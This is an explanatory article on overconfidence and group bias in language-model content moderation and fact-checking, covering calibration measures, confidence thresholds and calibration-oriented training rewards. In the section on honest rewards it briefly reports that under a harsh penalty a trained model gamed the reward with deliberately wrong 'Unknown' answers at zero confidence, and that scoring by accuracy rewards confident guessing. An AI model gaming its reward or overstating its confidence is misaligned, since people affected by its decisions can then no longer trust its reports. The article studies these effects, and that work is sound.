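# Overconfident language models and bias in content moderation and fact-checking

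## What confidence and bias mean for a moderation or fact-checking model

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay up on an online platform, and fact-checking means deciding whether a public claim is true. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do part of both jobs. They often assign high confidence to their mistakes, and these mistakes affect some people more than others. EFF, the American digital-rights group, wrote in 2026 that automated moderation has become "the new norm" and often harms marginalised groups the most.

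ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, includes a post whose writer says that "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing" they ever did, and also the most freeing. Human raters found it harmless, but when *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several small open models on it, two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it as unsafe. Suppose a platform runs such a model, the model flags the post with 97% confidence, and the platform removes it without human review. If the confidence had been 55%, the post would probably have gone to a human moderator, who could have cleared it in a few seconds.

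Platforms treat a model's confidence score as a safeguard. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). A higher threshold protects harmless posts only if wrong flags tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones. A harmless post flagged at 97% confidence would still be taken down after most increases in the threshold.

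The mistaken flag in the example would have happened at any confidence. It is a biased error if the model flags harmless posts about gay people more often than other harmless posts. Overconfidence added to the harm because no human reviewed the flag once the model had reported 97% confidence.

### From a post to a removal

A user reports a post, or the platform scans it automatically. A model then assigns the post a label, such as "hate speech", and a score, which is the probability that it breaks the rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses this prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team, whose decisions then become training data for the model.

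A simple version of that separate system needs two cut-offs. Using invented values, it could remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a person, and leave up those below 0.60. The score is not quite the same as the model's confidence in its answer. A post with a score of 0.03 gets the answer "harmless" with a confidence of 0.97.

When a moderation model is highly confident, its decision can replace a human reviewer's, whether it removes a post or clears it. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced automatic removal for posts with an "extremely high likelihood of violation". Wisniak's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that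 Meta is moving more review work to such models. An overconfident model can therefore delete a harmless post or clear a threat that no reviewer will then see.

### From a claim to a verdict

An automated fact-checking system usually picks out claims worth checking, searches for evidence, assigns a verdict and then writes a justification (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021). Some systems also look for an existing fact-check of the claim, as *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes for a series of shared research tasks on fact-checking.

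In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models carry out the full fact-checking sequence. Each model splits a complex claim into sub-claims. The original claim is entered into Google Search, and the model receives the title and snippet of the top result, which it condenses into a short statement of evidence. It then uses the claim, the sub-claims and the evidence to produce a justification and a verdict together. A title and a snippet provide little evidence, so a good part of the verdict presumably depends on what the model learned in training.

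Guo and colleagues prefer to call a claim "supported" or "refuted" by the evidence rather than "true" or "false", since many systems never assess the quality of the evidence. Some datasets add a label for too little information. A system can use this label for claims it cannot settle, roughly as a moderation system can send such cases to human review.

Unequal treatment can start with the choice of which claims to check. Guo and colleagues point out that claims from marginalised groups may draw more scrutiny than claims from the majority, while the general public may think misinformation that harms those groups less worth checking. A model trained on journalists' past choices can reproduce both biases. The explanation that follows a verdict is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* gives a small language model the professional fact-checkers' verdict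 and has it write an article supporting that verdict. A model that can do this can very likely also write an article supporting a wrong verdict.

### Reading confidence from a language model

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. It can be measured in several ways, which give different numbers.

One is the token probabilities. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Hu posed moderation as a choice between option A, flag, and option B, do not flag, and read the probabilities of the two letters. If A gets 0.64 and B gets 0.02, with the rest scattered over other tokens, rescaling the pair to sum to one gives 0.64/0.66, or 0.97. For an answer of *m* tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the usual measure is the geometric mean, for which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal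 the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i\right).$$

Taking the mean keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long.

An operator can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number along with its answer. Or the operator can put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence, so four "flag" answers out of five give 0.8. Asking for a number takes one call and works with any model. Sampling takes several calls, and token probabilities require access that companies sometimes withhold (Hu could not read them for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini).

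As a hypothetical example, these methods might give the coming-out post a confidence of 0.97 from the token probabilities, 0.80 from the model's stated number, and 1.00 from five identical samples. With a removal cut-off of 0.95, the system would send the post to a human if it used the stated number, but remove it if it used either of the other two. There are good reasons to expect such gaps.

A token probability depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to questions from four datasets and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset under the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 under the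 original prompt. Having the model choose between two letters reduces this problem, because there is only one way to write "A", but does not remove it. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set switched between mostly over-flagging and mostly under-flagging.

A model's stated confidence is also text the model generates, and it can change with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept DeepSeek Flash's and Claude Sonnet 5's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the confidence in each answer using equivalent wordings. Rewording alone moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

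Agreement among samples has a different weakness: a model can repeat a mistake. In the same study, all three further samples repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These numbers are tiny, but repeated mistakes matter for moderation. If a model has learned to associate talk of being gay with abuse, asking it five times will not reveal the association.

The best measure of a model's confidence depends on how it will be used. In all six of Hu's general-purpose models, the stated number matched accuracy better than the token probability did, but the token probability was better at ranking likely errors lowest. A platform might reasonably use the stated number if it wants 0.9 to mean "right nine times in ten", and the token probability if it wants to decide which posts to send to reviewers first.

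### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy on the same set of items. One wrong answer at 97% confidence is not enough to show overconfidence, because a calibrated model gets three in a hundred such answers wrong.

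The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 moderated posts and three bins.

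| Confidence bin | Posts | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 50 | 0.96 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.12. Average confidence over all 100 posts is 0.84 and accuracy is 0.74, so the model is overconfident by 0.10 overall. The ECE is larger than this gap because the model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. Most of the damage comes from the top bin, where ten wrong decisions have an average confidence of about 0.96 and a platform is least likely to ask a human to review the decision.

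All six general-purpose models Hu tested were overconfident on about 1,400 items, with ECEs from roughly 0.13 to 0.37. These overall figures can hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything and so was right about the harmful items and wrong about most of the harmless ones.

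The same split applies to groups. The calibration gap between groups is the ECE on content about one group minus the ECE on comparison content. Suppose a model gives every decision a confidence of 0.95 and is right 92% of the time on comparison posts but only 80% of the time on posts about Muslims. The ECEs are 0.03 and 0.15, and the gap is 0.12. The model is equally confident on both sets of posts, so the whole gap comes from its extra errors on posts about Muslims. A calibration gap alone is therefore not evidence that confidence causes the unfairness.

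### Counting the errors

Error rates measure how often a model's labels are wrong, regardless of its confidence. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a model flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of violating posts that it misses. Accuracy combines both kinds of error into one number. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, whereas OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, flagged 10% and missed 54%. OLMo also had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will moderate well.

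Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rules, and it depends heavily on how common violations are. In Hu's tests, gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. Half of the test items were harmful, so precision was about 89%. On a platform where 2% of posts break the rules, only about one flag in seven would be correct at the same error rates.

Equalized odds is a fairness condition that requires a model to have the same true-positive rate (the share of violating posts it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts it flags) for every group. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, will still be lower for a group if violations are rarer among posts about it. The model's confidence can also differ between groups. For example, a model that satisfies equalized odds could wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts about each of two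 groups, with confidence of 0.97 for one group and 0.60 for the other. The platform might then delete the first set automatically and have people check the second.

### Whose group?

A model is biased when its errors or its confidence differ systematically between groups. These groups can be the people that posts mention, the people who write the posts, or the people whose judgement counts as the correct answer. Studies differ in which of these they measure, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

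To test for bias against the people a post mentions, researchers can change the identity word and keep the rest of the sentence. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with 421 sentence templates and seven groups. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. This error fails to protect the group, the opposite of wrongly removing the coming-out post. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when only the identity word varied. In the full test set, those differences came mostly from reclaimed slurs, words that a group has taken over from its abusers, which the set included for only some groups.

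The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who writes it, because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend. Dialect and language also matter, and Wisniak notes that accuracy varies greatly between languages. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators whether they would report posts containing slurs against their own communities, first assuming the author was from the community and then assuming the author was from outside it. For two of the three slurs, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, were closer to the answers for an outside author, so community members using those words would be judged as outsiders.

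A model's accuracy depends on the choice of annotators, because it is measured as agreement with their labels. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models' predictions with labels from white and non-white men and women, and found that some models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. Calibration also depends on the choice of annotators. If a model flags 100 posts with 0.90 confidence and the majority of all annotators agrees with 90 of the flags, the model is perfectly calibrated on those posts. If annotators from the group concerned agree with only 70, the same outputs are overconfident by 0.20.

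Choosing in-group annotators may well improve the labels, but it doesn't settle which labels are right, because these annotators also disagree with each other. Within each community, Chance and colleagues' annotators scored between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected at random. Meyer and colleagues were able to check disputed trivia answers by hand, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. Before that check, correct answers mislabelled as incorrect had looked exactly like overconfidence. Labels for reclaimed slurs often can't be checked this way.

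## Why language models come out overconfident, and rewards for honest confidence

All six general-purpose models in Hu's moderation tests were overconfident, and much of that probably comes from how developers train models. In the first main stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, and its token probabilities tend to match its accuracy. In the second, post-training, the developer has the model answer questions and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward). This tends to push the probabilities too high.

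A small example shows why. Suppose that a model cannot tell the posts in some set apart, and that 60% of them break the rules. Let $\pi$ be the probability it gives to the answer "flag". Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, so the average penalty here is $-0.6\ln\pi - 0.4\ln(1-\pi)$. This is lowest at $\pi = 0.6$, where confidence equals the true rate. Now suppose that the developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

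$$0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\pi,$$

which is highest at $\pi = 1$. The best strategy is to answer "flag" every time, with a token probability of 1, although only 60% of those answers are right. Repeated samples would all agree as well. Real training usually stops short of this extreme, but the reward pushes in that direction.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should leave little miscalibration that could be fixed just by scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down. If such a change lowered the model's penalty, training would already have made it. The paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is less so.

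Kalai and colleagues also show that even a calibrated pretrained model will make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A well-calibrated fact-checking model has the same problem when it relies on memory for an obscure claim.

### When a guess costs nothing

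Right-or-wrong scoring also gives a model no reason to admit doubt. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so this scoring favors guessing across training runs as well as within each one.

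OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy is two percentage points higher. But if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

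Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in the question itself: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with chance *p* of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 3 points for *t* = 0.75 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9.

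Scoring by accuracy can also penalize a safeguard that reduces errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested one on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and withheld its answer if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so they would have ranked lower on an accuracy leaderboard with the safeguard than without it.

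Moderation prompts often force a choice in the same way, by allowing only "flag" or "do not flag". The confidence can still be right, because a calibrated model can answer "flag" at 0.55, but the usual way of reading the score can inflate it. In the earlier invented example, rescaling turned a token probability of 0.64 for "flag" into a confidence of 0.97. If part of the 0.34 left for other tokens went to the first words of replies like "It depends who wrote this", the rescaling discarded a sign of doubt. We would have to measure real moderation prompts one by one to know how much doubt is discarded this way.

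### Reward models that favour assured wording

For the many questions with no answer key, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers and use its scores as the reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether these models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. They took better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and attached random confidence scores. When two answers differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even if the answer was the worse one of its original pair.

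Their training runs suggest that this preference harms calibration when the reward model grades replies that include a confidence score. Before reinforcement learning, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.21 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Ordinary training against a reward model reduced it to 0.17 as accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, so reinforcement learning does not always make ECE worse. When some of the training prompts also asked for a confidence score, and the same reward model graded the replies, ECE was 0.22 despite slightly higher accuracy.

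Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, and *s* is the stated confidence. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 4 at full confidence and 2 at zero confidence. An answer that scores 1 earns 0 at full confidence and 2 at zero. On CommonsenseQA, the retrained reward model lowered ECE to 0.12 and the changed formula lowered it to 0.05, both with accuracy around 77%. Neither method needs an answer key, which is convenient for moderation, but if the reward model gives high scores to wrongful flags, both methods will reward confidence in them.

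Newer reward models still give higher scores to confident wording. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking those answers by 22.6% on average.

They then edited the models directly. A reward model turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, a vector **h**, and computes its score from that. By comparing average vectors for different kinds of answer, the researchers can find a direction **p** that corresponds to, say, a statement of high confidence. They then subtract that part of the vector:

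$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The edit removes the whole component when α = 1 and half of it when α = 0.5. For confidence, Fein and colleagues applied the edit to the directions linked to the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They recorded which label each reward model scored highest, and correlated that with whether the model had picked the right answer. The correlation would be 1 if confidence matched correctness perfectly, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

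| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The full edit doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had started with the highest correlations. In those two, the edit apparently removed useful information along with the bias. A developer would therefore need labelled answers to choose how strong to make the edit. Even the best result, 0.386, is modest. Fein and colleagues measured the reward models themselves, so the correlations do not show how well calibrated a language model would be after training on the edited rewards.

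The researchers expect this kind of edit to work poorly on more complex biases, such as those involving fairness. They did not test fairness, but they tried the edit on the tendency to agree with users. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. If the edit has similar problems with fairness, developers could correct a reward model's bias toward confidence and still need separate rewards that target group bias.

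### The arithmetic of an honest reward

Where there is an answer key, the developer can build honesty into the reward. Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the model's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

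$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Since the last term is zero only at *q* = *p*, the model gets the highest reward by stating its true chance of being right. For *p* = 0.6, stating 1.0 earns 0.20, stating 0.9 earns 0.27, and stating 0.6 earns 0.36. Going too low also reduces the reward, with 0.5 earning 0.35. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

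Doubling the squared penalty is enough to upset this balance. The best expected reward for trying to answer correctly becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one on hard questions.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open model, on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several paragraphs. On the hard questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a right-or-wrong reward, 20.3% with the reward above, and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. On a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence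 of 0.

This problem should affect fact-checking systems with three or more verdicts more than moderation tasks with two labels. The more likely of two labels always has at least a 50% chance of being right, but with three or more verdicts, even the most likely one can easily have a chance below 50%.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of each question's two relevant paragraphs, so the model had to answer some questions with incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and its confidence in the answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets it had not trained on.

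| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA add up to 100%, as they would if it stated almost total confidence in every answer. The calibration reward removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on maths problems, the right-or-wrong reward gave an ECE of 0.26 and accuracy of 72.9%, while the calibration reward gave an ECE of 0.10 and accuracy of 72.7%.

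The top row shows that the model's stated confidence was badly calibrated before any reward training, which suggests that post-training is not solely to blame. Pretraining may calibrate token probabilities, but these differ from the number a model writes when someone asks for its confidence. Right-or-wrong training lowered ECE on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose so much, and raised it on the sets where accuracy hardly changed. Token probabilities were also unreliable after that training, with an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the written reasoning, which usually reaches an answer before the model writes its final one.

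Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

Even with an ECE of 0.03, the model's confidence scores don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence only 69% of the time, so a platform that used such scores to find likely mistakes would miss many of them. On unfamiliar questions the ECE was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

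Several papers work on the remaining problems. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) repeats the criticism that right-or-wrong rewards do nothing to lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers, and looks for alternatives to having the model write its confidence as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a weakness in the calibration reward as well. The usual training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones, so the model can learn only from the confidence values in those samples. If every sample states 95%, the model can't learn that 60% would have earned a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence statements within the reasoning to the one given with the answer.

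Tan and colleagues compared rewards ranging from lenient on overconfidence to heavily punishing it. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfident models, and the trend held for nearly every combination of model and dataset. A platform might want a stricter reward for automatic removals, where an overconfident mistake does more harm than an underconfident one, but this could make the model less accurate. The strictest reward cut accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult maths set from 53% to 33%.

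### Wrong labels look like overconfidence

All these figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose a moderation model classifies 95% of posts correctly in each of two groups and always states 0.95 confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong in one group, the model's measured accuracy there is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, and it appears overconfident by 0.09. If only 2% are wrong in the comparison group, it appears overconfident by about 0.02 there. An auditor would report a calibration gap of about 0.07 between the groups, caused entirely by label errors.

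Meyer and colleagues found errors of this size in TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions. Their check also raised Claude Sonnet 5's measured accuracy from 88% to 92%. The answer key had included "James Hazell" but not "Hazell", and it had listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. After the check, the ECE of the stated confidence was only 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.05 for Sonnet. They write that the corrections substantially improved measured calibration, but they don't give the ECE from before the check.

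Automatic judges can be much less reliable than answer keys. In the same study, Sonnet compared 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek with Wikipedia articles and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and overturned 15. Anyone who used Sonnet's verdicts to measure DeepSeek's overconfidence would have counted four times as many false claims as the researchers confirmed.

In these checks, Meyer and colleagues inspected only the answers marked as wrong, but label errors can also hide overconfidence. If annotators and a model both mislabel a reclaimed slur as abuse, the model's confident flag counts as correct, so an audit of only the apparent errors will miss it.

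A calibration reward can train label errors into the model. It teaches the model to state its chance of agreeing with the label, which is its chance of being right only if the labels are right. If annotators have applied the label "abusive" to posts about coming out, the reward will favour flagging such posts with high confidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) measured against those labels will be very low even though the flags are wrong.

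### Good calibration on average, poor calibration for a group

Even with perfect labels, a model can be well calibrated over all posts but poorly calibrated for one group. Suppose 90% of posts are comparison posts, on which a model is right 92% of the time, and 10% are about a minority group, on which it is right 72% of the time. Overall accuracy is 90%. If the model states a confidence of 0.90 on every post, its overall ECE is zero. But its ECE is 0.02 on the comparison posts and 0.18 on the posts about the minority group, a gap of 0.16.

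In principle the reward discourages this. The expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)² for each post, so a model that could tell the two kinds of post apart would earn most by stating 0.92 on one and 0.72 on the other. But that would raise the average reward only from 0.8100 to 0.8136, less than half of one percent, and ordinary training noise could easily hide the gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this kind of reward as a correct incentive for calibration but not a guarantee of it. The incentive is weakest for the groups that make up the smallest share of the training data, because separating them adds the least to the average reward.

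The main experiments on these methods can't settle whether this happens in moderation. Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, Leng and colleagues and Fein and colleagues all tested confidence on question answering and mathematics, and none of those tests compared demographic groups. The ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions suggests that a platform should not expect calibration learned elsewhere to carry over to its own posts. It would probably have to train the model on moderation data and measure calibration separately for each group.

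Even with perfect calibration for each group, the model in the example would still misclassify 28% of posts about the minority and 8% of other posts. But its confidence on posts about the minority would be 0.72 instead of 0.90, so a platform with a removal cut-off of 0.85 would no longer delete any of those posts automatically.

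## How a confidence threshold turns overconfidence into unequal treatment

When a platform automatically removes posts that score above a cut-off, overconfidence about one group leads it to wrongly delete posts about that group at a higher rate. In an invented example, a platform removes every post that scores 0.9 or more. The posts are about two groups, A and B, and the removed posts average 0.95 for each group.

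| | Posts about A | Posts about B |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Violating posts | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 95,000 | 9,000 |
| Removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Rightly removed | 950 | 350 |
| Wrongly removed | 50 | 150 |
| Precision | 95% | 70% |
| True-positive rate | 19% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 1.67% |

The model's confidence matches its accuracy on the removed posts about A but exceeds it by 25 percentage points on those about B. The platform removes 50 of the 95,000 harmless posts about A and 150 of the 9,000 about B, so its false-positive rate is about 32 times as high for B.

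An auditor would miss this with the usual calibration check. Across both groups, the 1,500 removed posts have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.867, a gap of 0.083. But they make up only 1.4% of all posts, so they add about 0.001 to the pooled expected calibration error (ECE). Even in an audit of posts about B alone, the removed posts would add only 0.0125 to the ECE. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to measure calibration among the removed posts, separately for each group.

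### Splitting the 32-fold gap

The groups differ in precision, in base rate (the share of posts that break the rules) and in true-positive rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that links all three to the false-positive rate. With *p* for the base rate, it is

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{true-positive rate}.$$

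Multiplying the true-positive rate by the number of violating posts gives the number of correct removals. Multiplying that number by the middle fraction, the ratio of wrong to correct removals, gives the number of wrong removals. Dividing the wrong removals by the number of harmless posts gives the false-positive rate.

| Factor | A | B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds, *p*/(1 − *p*) | 0.053 | 0.111 | 2.1 |
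| Wrong removals per right removal | 0.053 | 0.429 | 8.1 |
| True-positive rate | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| False-positive rate | 0.0005 | 0.0167 | 32 |

If the removals of posts about B were 95% precise, as the model's confidence implies, and the true-positive rate stayed the same, the platform would wrongly remove about 18 posts about B instead of 150, a false-positive rate of 0.20%. Overconfidence therefore multiplies wrongful removals about eightfold. A fourfold gap would remain without it because B attracts more abuse for its size and the model catches more of that abuse, so the wrongful removals, even at 5% of all removals, fall on relatively few harmless posts.

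Reporting these factors is safer than saying what percentage of the gap overconfidence caused, because that percentage depends on the order of the corrections. Correcting B's precision first removes 91% of the gap in percentage points, while equalising the base rates and true-positive rates first removes 77%. Both figures are correct, even though they add up to well over 100%.

The eightfold figure also depends on what replaces the overconfident model. To reach 95% precision and still catch 350 violating posts, the platform needs a model that better distinguishes attacks from harmless posts. Calibrating the current model's confidence would instead reduce the number of removals. If the model can't tell the 500 removed posts apart, its calibrated score for each is 0.70, which is below the cut-off. The 150 harmless posts stay up, but so do the 350 attacks unless a moderator reviews them. If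 the model can pick out 200 posts that are 95% likely to be violating, it removes those, 10 of them wrongly. Its true-positive rate for B is then 19%, the same as for A, and its false-positive rate is 0.11%. The remaining 2.1-fold gap is due entirely to the base-rate factor.

Hu found that a simple rescaling of confidence scores lowered calibration error for every model tested without changing any predicted label. After such a correction, a platform that removes posts only when the score is above 0.9 could make far fewer mistakes, while one that acts on the labels alone would make the same mistakes as before.

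Precision can differ between groups without overconfidence. Chouldechova points out that even well-calibrated scores can give unequal precision above a cut-off, because the scores can be spread differently in each group. If the removed posts had average scores of 0.98 for A and 0.92 for B, and both figures were accurate, B would have about four times as many wrong removals per right removal as A. This section's example rules this out by giving both groups an average of 0.95.

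Biased labels distort measured calibration and can also inflate a group's base rate. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 posts about B labeled as violating are really harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, and that the model removed 100 of them. B's true false-positive rate is then 2.7%, and part of its apparently higher base rate came from annotator bias. Chouldechova's data on criminal defendants had a similar problem, because they recorded reoffending only when the police caught it.

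### Raising the cut-off

A platform worried about wrongful removals can require more confidence before it removes content. *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working*, from the R Street Institute, reports that Meta's mistaken removals in the United States fell by 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Meta named its stricter confidence requirement as a main reason, but it had also switched off some faulty automated systems.

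We cannot tell from a fall of that size whether the groups became more equal. In the invented example, suppose half of each group's removed posts score above 0.95, with an average score of 0.98. The model is calibrated for A, so 490 of A's 500 posts are violating. For B it is still right only 70% of the time, so 175 of 250 are. If the platform raises the cut-off to 0.95, wrongful removals fall from 200 to 85, and B's fall from 150 to 75. People who post about B are better off, but the false-positive rate for B is now 79 times the rate for A, and the platform removes 665 violating posts instead of 1,300.

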